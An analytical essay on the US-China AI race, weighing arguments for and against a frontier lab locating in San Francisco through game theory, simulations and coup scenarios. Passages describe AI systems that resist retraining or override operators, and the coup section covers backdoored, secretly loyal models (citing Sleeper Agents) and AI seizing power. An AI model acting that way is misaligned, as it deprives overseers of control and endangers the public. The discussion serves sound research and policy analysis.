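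Labs could afford some safety measures even without a lead in the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the testing rules then under discussion would cost about 1% as much as training a model, and guesses that the next round of demands would add another 1%. The length of the lead matters for expensive measures, such as leaving a finished model unused for half a year.

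The lead is also useful only if the lab that holds it can use it to slow down. A lab that is 18 months ahead of China but one month ahead of another lab in San Francisco would lose its place if it paused for six months, unless its American competitors also stopped, through an agreement or a government order. A US location is an advantage here because one government has authority over nearly all the leading labs. It is uncertain whether that government would tell them to stop, or whether a lab would stop voluntarily, though Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months.

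Finally, a badly guarded lab in San Francisco might help China more than it helps the United States stay ahead, because theft can quickly erase a lead. If China copied the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could begin improving the system itself, and it would overtake the Americans if it took fewer precautions.

### Safer, or better governed?

People who say it would be worse for China to win may fear that humans would lose control of AI or, if they kept it, that the Communist Party would shape the future. One LessWrong comment attributes roughly two fifths of the harm to the first worry and three fifths to the second, but this is a quick guess prefaced with "maybe". The comment is probably by Ryan Greenblatt, who also wrote the five scenarios above and discusses his estimates of takeover risk elsewhere in the thread. Another participant gives slightly more weight to the extra time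 for safety work that a lead provides, and adds that he would not be surprised to reverse his ordering within six months. People who have thought about this for years seem unsure of these numbers.

The distinction between the two worries still matters because a US lead reduces them under different conditions. It improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down and work on safety. If American labs race ahead regardless, the only remaining benefit is the hope of a better-governed future. Someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence on the present timetable would expect neither benefit, since it makes no difference whose system escapes. Someone who expects control to be easy will care almost entirely about who directs the system.

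*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* notes that most research on misaligned AI has come from the West, and guesses that far fewer people in China deeply understand the risk. The essay attributes part of this to the West's general lead in AI research, so the difference could shrink as China catches up. On who would govern better, Aschenbrenner's point about correcting mistakes is the strongest argument for the fourth premise. The argument holds only while American institutions can still correct mistakes, and he admits that anyone with superintelligence would be strongly tempted to crush opposition.

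Neither worry is much of a reason to prefer San Francisco to London. Aschenbrenner writes of "the free world" and Amodei of a coalition, and a British lab would add to a democratic lead almost as much as an American one. The case for San Francisco also needs practical reasons, such as that a single government could coordinate a pause more easily, or that a lab there would be better protected from spies.

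### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern challenges supporters of a race to say what would happen if the United States got AGI a year or two before China, and what it would do with its lead. An American success would prove that AGI was possible and reveal something about how to build it, and China would start a crash programme. If China had its own AGI a year later, the Americans would have gained a year of supremacy but created the race they had hoped to avoid.

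The Americans could sabotage the Chinese programme with AI-driven hacking. They would have to break into systems that China had good reason to disconnect and guard, and keep doing so for as long as China kept trying, without provoking a war. Bombing the data centres would be more reliable but far more dangerous. Gwern imagines the United States asking the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes. China has a veto in the Security Council, so in practice a president would have to order an attack on a nuclear power without UN approval.

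Aschenbrenner prefers a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up building its own superintelligence. For this to work, China would have to believe that it had lost and that the United States would keep its word after becoming too strong for anyone to punish. Inspectors would also need a way to detect a secret programme. Amodei's coalition would spread the same bargain over many countries and years, which might make the promise more credible, but it would need more time than Gwern's scenario allows. If China never joined, Amodei would have the democracies contain it.

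Aschenbrenner says this approach worked with nuclear weapons, but the history is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States, still the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons, came in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb, and China did not join until 1992. Gwern argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Hitler, should have asked what the bomb was for once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project.

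The winner could also do nothing drastic, enjoy a year of rapid growth and use the time for safety research. That would make the first AGI safer, but China's might still escape control. To prevent this, the Americans would have to give their safety methods to China, and the Chinese would have to use them, even if that slowed them down. Alternatively, the first AGI could improve itself so quickly that China never caught up. Gwern's problem would then disappear, but one country, or one company, would be permanently stronger than everyone else.

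Gwern calls it unserious to say that the winner will simply ask its AGIs for a plan. A cleverer adviser does not help if every workable plan is one that people were already unwilling to carry out, though an AGI might invent a better method of inspection that made a deal possible. Still, a government that has not decided beforehand how to use its lead will probably do whatever is easiest, which may well be to keep racing.

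### niplav's estimate

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer niplav, uses a Monte Carlo simulation to compare a race to build transformative AI with a world in which the United States drops out and China continues alone. The simulation draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity and averages the results.

Extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds the AI without time pressure has an average value of 1. niplav chose the other inputs by judgement. The last column below shows the value of each future multiplied by the chance of survival.

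| Who builds it | Average risk of catastrophe | Average value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Racing scored higher than letting China proceed alone, which surprised niplav. Based on the averages, a race is worth 0.855q + 0.64(1 − q), where q is again the chance that the United States is first. This exceeds 0.72, the value of letting China proceed alone, whenever q is above about 38%. In the simulation q is about 53%, so a race is worth roughly 0.75.

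That 53% is oddly low for a country with a one-year head start, but the simulation draws the American and Chinese dates independently from a range of several decades, so one year hardly matters. A commenter suggested giving both countries the same underlying date and placing China a year behind, give or take a year. Correcting the model's most obvious flaw in this way would strengthen its conclusion, because the United States would be first about 84% of the time and the value of a race would rise to 0.82.

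The assumed risks of catastrophe matter more. In the original version, the two choices would tie if China's risk without a race were 11% instead of 15%. niplav expected safety to depend mostly on how hard the technical problem is and little on human effort, which is close to assuming that racing does limited harm, as another commenter objected. niplav also picked the 10% figure to suit a typical reader. In the comments, niplav's own estimates of the risk were about 60%, mostly from races, and 45% without a race. If those figures apply to both countries, China alone is worth 0.47 and an American victory 0.38, so racing is worse even if the United States is certain to win.

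The simulation also included a campaign for the international consortium, with China building the AI alone if the campaign failed. Campaigning did better than racing at a 20% chance of success, but not at 10%. Based on the averages, the break-even point is about 12%, but it rises to 38% if the United States would win the race 84% of the time.

No version of the simulation includes a United States that stays ahead while going more slowly, which Amodei says is the purpose of a lead. If the United States drops out in the simulation, China takes more care and about four years longer, but niplav assumed the size of that response. Formal models of racing are meant to derive it from each side's incentives.

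niplav's model gives a rough sense of how much one lab's location matters. Suppose a lab's departure from the United States cut the American chance of winning by five percentage points, which would be a lot for a single company. The expected value of a race would then fall by about 0.01 in the model. The move would make up for that loss if it also calmed both countries enough to lower each one's risk of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points.

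## The case that a US location feeds a dangerous race

niplav had to guess how much more carefully China would build AI if the United States stopped racing. People who think a US location raises the risk expect American behaviour to have a large effect on China, because of how an American lab looks from Beijing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made agreements with the Pentagon, so a Chinese official has good reason to count them as part of American military power, even though both are private and one of them is fighting the Pentagon in court.

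Scholars of international relations call this problem a security dilemma. One country arms itself to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms itself too, and both end up worse off. AI is especially prone to it because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Chinese officials cannot measure the military value of a model that a company in San Francisco has trained but not released. A cautious government will guess high and spend more on its own AI than an accurate estimate would justify.

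American rhetoric makes a high guess more likely. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei hoped that "robust military superiority" for democracies might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that statements like these give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

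Chinese progress affects American labs in a similar way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. An impressive Chinese release therefore makes caution harder to defend at American labs, and American releases presumably have the same effect in China. Both U and C in the earlier formula rise as a result.

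### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual assumptions behind racing and ask what else follows from them. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, capability would have to jump very fast, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The new capability would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

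A Chinese government that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Waiting could leave it permanently at Washington's mercy. It would risk nuclear war if it attacked American data centres or chip factories, but it might hope to keep the conflict small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. It could reasonably doubt that an American president would start a nuclear exchange over a damaged data centre. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which, although the players did not face the real dangers of war, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

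They find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not have noticed that superintelligence matters. But then there would be no Chinese competitor to beat.
- The United States might keep its project secret. China could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, however, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
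- China might think it was likely enough to win that an attack was not worth the risk. That would require a very close race, in which the Americans had no spare time for safety work.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the model weights, the American lead will not last, but if they cannot, China has a stronger reason to use force.

The assumptions also imply that loss of control would be more dangerous. An AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed rival could overpower its own makers if they lost control of it. They would also be more likely to lose control, because the sudden jump in capability that left rivals behind would leave little time to find out whether existing safety methods still worked. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They add that even an obedient superintelligence could destroy democracy in the country that built it.

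This argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who holds all these assumptions and concedes the danger of a first strike. It is weaker against someone who expects gradual progress and wants a modest American lead as insurance. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. But a frontier lab in San Francisco contributes to both the advantage and the race, and the Chinese government may not be able to tell which one the US government intends.

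### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of racing often reply that both countries might prefer to stop but that neither can risk it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a version in order to criticise it. Each cell below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese second.

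| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

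Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, sometimes called a stag hunt:

| Trust dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a country that races alone scores only 2, because it may still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. Each country does best by matching the other, whether the other shows restraint or races.

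Whether inspections could end the race depends on which game the two countries are playing. In the trust dilemma, proof that China has stopped is enough reason for the United States to stop too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States would still have no reason to stop, since racing alone would give it a payoff of 4. An agreement would also need penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs, and few penalties would outweigh what a government believes to be its survival.

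Evidence that China is holding back does not have to be conclusive to make restraint the better choice. Let p be the probability that China is holding back. With the payoffs in the second table, the United States has an expected payoff of 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2 + 2p from racing, so racing is better whatever the value of p.

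The 11% depends heavily on invented numbers. In the second table, a country that holds back alone does only one point worse than in a mutual race. If a government considered holding back alone a catastrophe and scored it at −100, it would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would also hold back. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but inspections would have to be far better.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a fairly small doubt that China will hold back is enough to make the United States go ahead. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would build it. Inspectors could change that decision only by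 bringing the government's estimate for China below 10%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by revising the first table in stages. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. After these changes, racing is still never worse than restraint. Both yield 3 if the other country holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the other country races. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation, and possibly deterrence, would make AI safer. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being feasible and valuable, which supporters of racing deny.

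### Could inspectors tell?

Arms-control treaties are rare partly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets, a point Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections work best when the military version of a technology is easy to distinguish from the civilian one and when the rest of the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because no economy yet relies on superintelligence.

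Katzke and Futerman may be too optimistic about verification. Labs now train ever more capable models for commercial reasons, and an inspector might struggle to distinguish a forbidden project from a commercial one. The US government might also not want Chinese inspectors near data centres whose owners supply the US military. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI, which would help. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

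### A model of cutting corners

The games above treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask instead how much safety each competitor would give up. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. Safety is therefore a handicap. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

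A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It would then succeed with probability of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The highest level of safety the leader can afford is therefore

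s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the second row, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to draw level, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.1. Staying behind gives it 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.1, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. Halving the lead to 0.2 at the same enmity raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

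Aschenbrenner could use this equation too, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. But safety can fall if the leader lengthens its lead in a way that frightens the runner-up. If the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.6 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, though some governments might feel that way. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

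More competitors usually make disaster more likely. The equations give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five if capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is.

Information about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In a model with two teams and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability and about 42% if every team knows them all. A runner-up that learns it is close behind has a reason to gamble, and the leader has to respond. This complicates inspections, because inspectors would ideally report whether a country was keeping its promise without revealing how close it was to the frontier.

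Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified, and it cannot estimate the real risk. In the model, teams compete only once, cannot stop, and lose exactly one unit of capability for each unit of safety they add. The model is more useful for checking whether a particular change raises or lowers the risk.

### Moving a lab to neutral ground

Location does not appear in the model, so a move matters only if it changes something that does, most obviously enmity. In the derivation above, the enmity that limits the leader's safety is the runner-up's. If the leading lab is in San Francisco and the runner-up is in Hangzhou, the relevant enmity is how much China would mind the leader's success. China might mind less if the leading lab were in a country it did not regard as a rival.

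But moving could also shorten the lead, because the lab might lose staff or access to chips. Safety rises only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. If the lead were 0.4 and enmity 0.8, a move that cut the lead to 0.3 would have to bring enmity below 0.6 to improve safety.

China would also have to believe that the lab was neutral. Moving to Canada or Britain, both American allies, might do little to reassure China. The lab would probably still use American-designed chips and employ many Americans, and the US government might replace it by giving more help to the lab's competitors.

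The leading lab's closest competitor may be another company in San Francisco rather than a Chinese lab. In that case, moving one of them abroad would not reduce their rivalry, and it would put them under different governments. Two governments now have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading labs and could in principle agree to restrain them. If a lab moved to a neutral country, the two governments would also need a third government's consent. The move could make an agreement less urgent but also harder to reach.

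### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, whose paper dates from October 2026, argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers.

The simplest objection to racing is that the United States could lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence yet, so American racing might create the competitor that Americans fear. A lead is also hard to keep. Their earlier paper says that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the best-resourced states. China could therefore steal a model it was unable to build. They suspect that even without theft, a country could be first at every stage and never dominate its rivals, because a decisive advantage would require a very large gap in capability, such as having AI at "level 30" when a rival is at "level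 15".

Their second danger is war, which they think could start even if neither country decides to destroy the other's AI. A race would encourage both militaries to automate more decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons. Since AI makes military strength hard to measure, both countries might expect to win. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the most obvious place for such a war to start.

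Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the deliberate attack at the centre of *The Manhattan Trap*. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or doubt that an attack would work, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like a harmless activity. They might think differently if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States, after all, risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger of a pre-emptive attack seems more likely to stay small for years and then rise sharply near the end of the race, when there would be least time to negotiate, than to remain constant.

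The third danger is loss of control. A race would take time and people away from safety research, discourage cooperation on it and make developers more secretive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a better one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous, and these are of little use if the race keeps developers from stopping.

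Supporters of faster development reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would also delay safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research. But better models do not make lawmaking, treaty negotiations or public debate much faster.

The United States could reduce some of this danger without any agreement. During the Cold War it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident. Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods of controlling AI for the same reason. An American lab could publish such methods from San Francisco, and if Chinese labs used them, C would fall along with U.

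### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In his October 2024 post *The Hopium Wars*, he distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to build AGI a suicide race because he expects developers to succeed before anybody knows how to control AGI.

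If he is right, U and C are both close to 1, and a lab's location matters only if it changes how soon somebody finishes.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals, such as discovering medicines. He wants each country to require proof that a more general system is safe before anyone deploys it, much as regulators do for drugs and jet engines. He also wants each country to restrict the development of systems that might be uncontrollable. He expects governments to do this out of self-interest, without first needing to trust each other. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

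This would largely solve the problem of verification, since no government would secretly build something it expected to be destroyed by. But both governments would have to share Tegmark's pessimism, and he overstates how widely experts share it. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), his reply to the congressional commission, he claims the leading experts agree that there is no way to predict or control such a system. Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided on how hard control would be. AI researchers were also split in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

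If the chance of losing control is 10% or 20%, it still matters a great deal who wins the race. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* says the main disagreement is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who accepts everything Tegmark says about racing, but fears tyranny much more than runaway AI, could still want the United States to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

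Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the idea "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would wreck the project through covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and would bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Each country would expect this and so would not start racing.

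Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in the plan, because it could slow both countries and give them time for safety work and diplomacy. It also needs less trust than a treaty. But they doubt it would last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without enormous data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets.

A strategy of sabotaging rival AI labs could also become much more violent than its designers intend. Labs may use AI to defend their computers, and cyberattacks have rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage even in wartime. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, an attacker would have only missiles left. It might also bomb the wrong building, or bomb the intended one because it had misunderstood what the computers there were doing.

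The threat also has to be clear in advance. A government that does not take superintelligence seriously will not expect anyone to go to war over it, so it may cross a line without knowing the line exists. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, whereas the most advanced AI changes every few months. Another objection is that countries in a permanent confrontation would want AI that was good at gaining power over an enemy, which may be a bad trait to encourage in a system people hope to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether deterrence would be better than nothing.

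A lab's location matters more for this proposal than for most. American nuclear weapons protect a data centre in Virginia, so China would take an enormous risk by bombing it. A data centre in a neutral country without nuclear weapons would be easier to threaten. Deterrence might work better there, with less chance of nuclear war, but the host country would have to accept being a target.

### If China races anyway

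All these arguments for restraint face the objection that China may race whatever the United States does. In that case most of the danger would exist anyway, and American restraint would mainly improve China's chance of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the United States cannot be certain China will race, and that China is less likely to race if the United States does not. They do not say what the United States should do if it is certain.

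This is reasonable, but governments have to choose while they are unsure. Even in a trust dilemma, racing is the better choice for a country that has too little confidence that the other will hold back. Mutual restraint can be stable, but the United States would still need some evidence that China was holding back. If inspectors could not provide it, both countries might race even though neither wanted to.

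Political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could thwart the kinds of disarming strike and missile shield that Aschenbrenner imagines, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do. They add that a government that mistakenly feared a first strike could still be quick to launch its own weapons in a crisis.

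If Fearon is right, the country that finishes second keeps its deterrent. The best reason for racing then disappears, and so does China's best reason for attacking American data centres. In the trust dilemma, a country that held back while its rival raced would fall behind economically but would no longer be at its rival's mercy. If that outcome were even slightly better than a mutual race, the United States would do best to hold back whatever China did.

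## The case that a US location puts too much power in too few hands

A few people would control an American superintelligence, and they might be able to ignore everybody else in the country. People who argue about racing usually leave this risk out because they treat the United States as a single player that wins or loses. Someone can fear this outcome without trusting the Chinese government or expecting a war. On this view, U in the earlier formula (the risk if the United States is first) would be high even if humans kept control of the AI and China never responded.

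### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can arrest opponents, run a tax office or guard a parliament alone. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The assembly voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to protesters and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

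Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, which limits their power even when no constitution does. AI could remove that limit by replacing soldiers and officials. Workers would lose influence too, since a government that drew its revenue from automated industries would have less to fear from a general strike.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways they could do it.

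A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, perhaps openly. The US president is commander-in-chief, so a rule that military AI must follow the chain of command would sound normal, and competition with China would be a respectable reason to hurry. Human soldiers swear to defend the Constitution and have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, but an AI will refuse such orders only if somebody has trained it to.

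The head of a lab could instead train models to be secretly loyal to him. They would behave normally in tests and daily use, so the army and government agencies would install them without suspecting anything. If those models helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But responding to a fixed trigger is much simpler than lasting political loyalty, which would require the model to judge when and how to help the head of the lab.

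A few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers. This becomes more dangerous if AI automates AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in capability.

In the United States, a president and a lab's chief executive each have what the other lacks.

| Who might act | What they already have | What they lack | Likeliest method |
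|---|---|---|---|
| A president | Command of the armed forces and federal agencies | The models and the staff to train them | AI that openly obeys the president |
| A lab's chief executive | The best models and control over their training | Soldiers and legal authority | Hidden loyalties or exclusive access |
| Both together | All of these | Secrecy, if many people have to know | Any of the three |

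A chief executive acting alone would probably find it hardest to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that a government starts with far more force than a company, can monitor it and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. No stronger domestic authority could do the same to a government's own project, so a company and a government acting together are more worrying than a rogue company. A lab's location therefore matters somewhat, because a plot between a chief executive and the head of government would be more dangerous in the United States, which has the world's most powerful armed forces, than in Canada.

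Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to adopt and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, look for hidden loyalties in their models and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the labs more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that one corrupted model could not control everything.

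Some of these safeguards will be hard to reconcile with what governments want. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the US military dislikes suppliers limiting what it can order, and a model that refuses to help with a coup imposes such a limit. Training an AI to refuse orders could also make it harder to control. Katzke and Futerman compare a safe superintelligence to a soldier who refuses illegal orders, and conclude that its moral or constitutional principles would have to override its operators' instructions. But an AI that overrides its operators on principle is uncomfortably close to one that nobody can stop. A partial solution would be to train the AI to decline an order but never to resist being switched off or retrained, though somebody would still have to decide who was allowed to retrain it.

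A coup carried out with AI could also lead to humans losing control of it. The coup's leaders would have to trust the AI with weapons, computers and government offices, and they would have few people to supervise it, because they would have used AI to avoid needing a large staff. If they were wrong to trust it, it would already have most of what it needed to take power.

### From "could" to "would"

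Katzke and Futerman also argue that the case for racing implies a domestic danger. A superintelligence that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat American police forces and any part of the American army that objected. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman say this would make a successful coup "far more likely", and doubt that liberal democracy would survive even if the United States won the race.

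If Aschenbrenner's assumptions are right, it is hard to deny that the people in control *could* seize power, but showing that they *would* takes a further argument. Every US president since Truman has been able to order the use of nuclear weapons, and none has used them to govern Americans by threat. Part of the reason is that nuclear weapons can't do the work of running a country, such as staffing a ministry or arresting a senator. AI could do both, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

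If a coup in the United States is very unlikely today, one that is "far more likely", say ten times as likely, might still be improbable. But leaders would be tempted to abuse their advantage for as long as it lasted. Suppose each leader who inherits such a system has a 5% chance of abusing it. The chance that at least one of ten leaders does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the leaders' choices are independent, but it shows why trusting the present leaders is not enough. Dividing control among several bodies, or ending the monopoly after a few years, would reduce the risk more reliably than choosing a better first leader.

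Katzke and Futerman may understate the problem in one respect. An AI would have to defeat China's nuclear deterrent to overpower China, but it could make a coup possible in the United States just by replacing enough of the people who might refuse to take part. A system well short of superintelligence might be able to do that. People who doubt that any lead over China could be decisive therefore still have reason to worry about American democracy.

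They also think racing makes the problem harder to solve. Making a superintelligence answerable to democratic institutions would take work in law, political philosophy and institutional design as well as engineering. A rushed project would leave little time for this work, and a secret one could not consult the public.

### One American lab or several?

The fear of concentrated power is strongest if the United States has only one lab. A government could bring this about by merging the existing labs or by shutting down all but the leading one. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, by Hadshar and Davidson, tentatively argues against centralising in this way.

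They expect a merger to reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project could still compete, and regulation might restrain several labs without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. It gives labs a reason to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer AI if customers can tell which AI is safer.

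A single project could move faster against China by combining all the American labs' chips. But it would be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and China might centralise its own labs in response, possibly faster than the Americans did.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any current lab, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice hidden loyalties in its models. Without competitors, it could keep its best systems to itself instead of selling them, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president has time to work closely with one project but not with six.

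A government could try to limit such a project's power, for example by letting it do only the expensive initial training and safety tests and requiring it to share its models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson like this idea but doubt that such rules would last. Competing companies sell access to their models because they need the money, whereas a single project would do so only because a rule required it, and it could ignore the rule once it became powerful enough.

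Security is the strongest argument on the other side. Several readers of the essay thought that Hadshar and Davidson had underrated it, since a thief needs to break into only the weakest lab. One reader illustrated this with made-up numbers. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights, they would have a 33% chance against each of three labs, because they must divide their effort. Their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. By the same formula, each lab would have to cut its own risk to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project.

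This assumes that the three attempts are independent. If the spies' success depended on one flaw in software that all three labs shared, they would get into all three or none, and the overall risk would be 33%, which is lower than for the single project. One of the pair replied that the real test was whether each lab's security was good enough, and expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects to a high standard. The single project might also have more employees to bribe than the separate labs combined. It would be a more attractive target too, because China would take its creation as a sign that the United States was determined to dominate.

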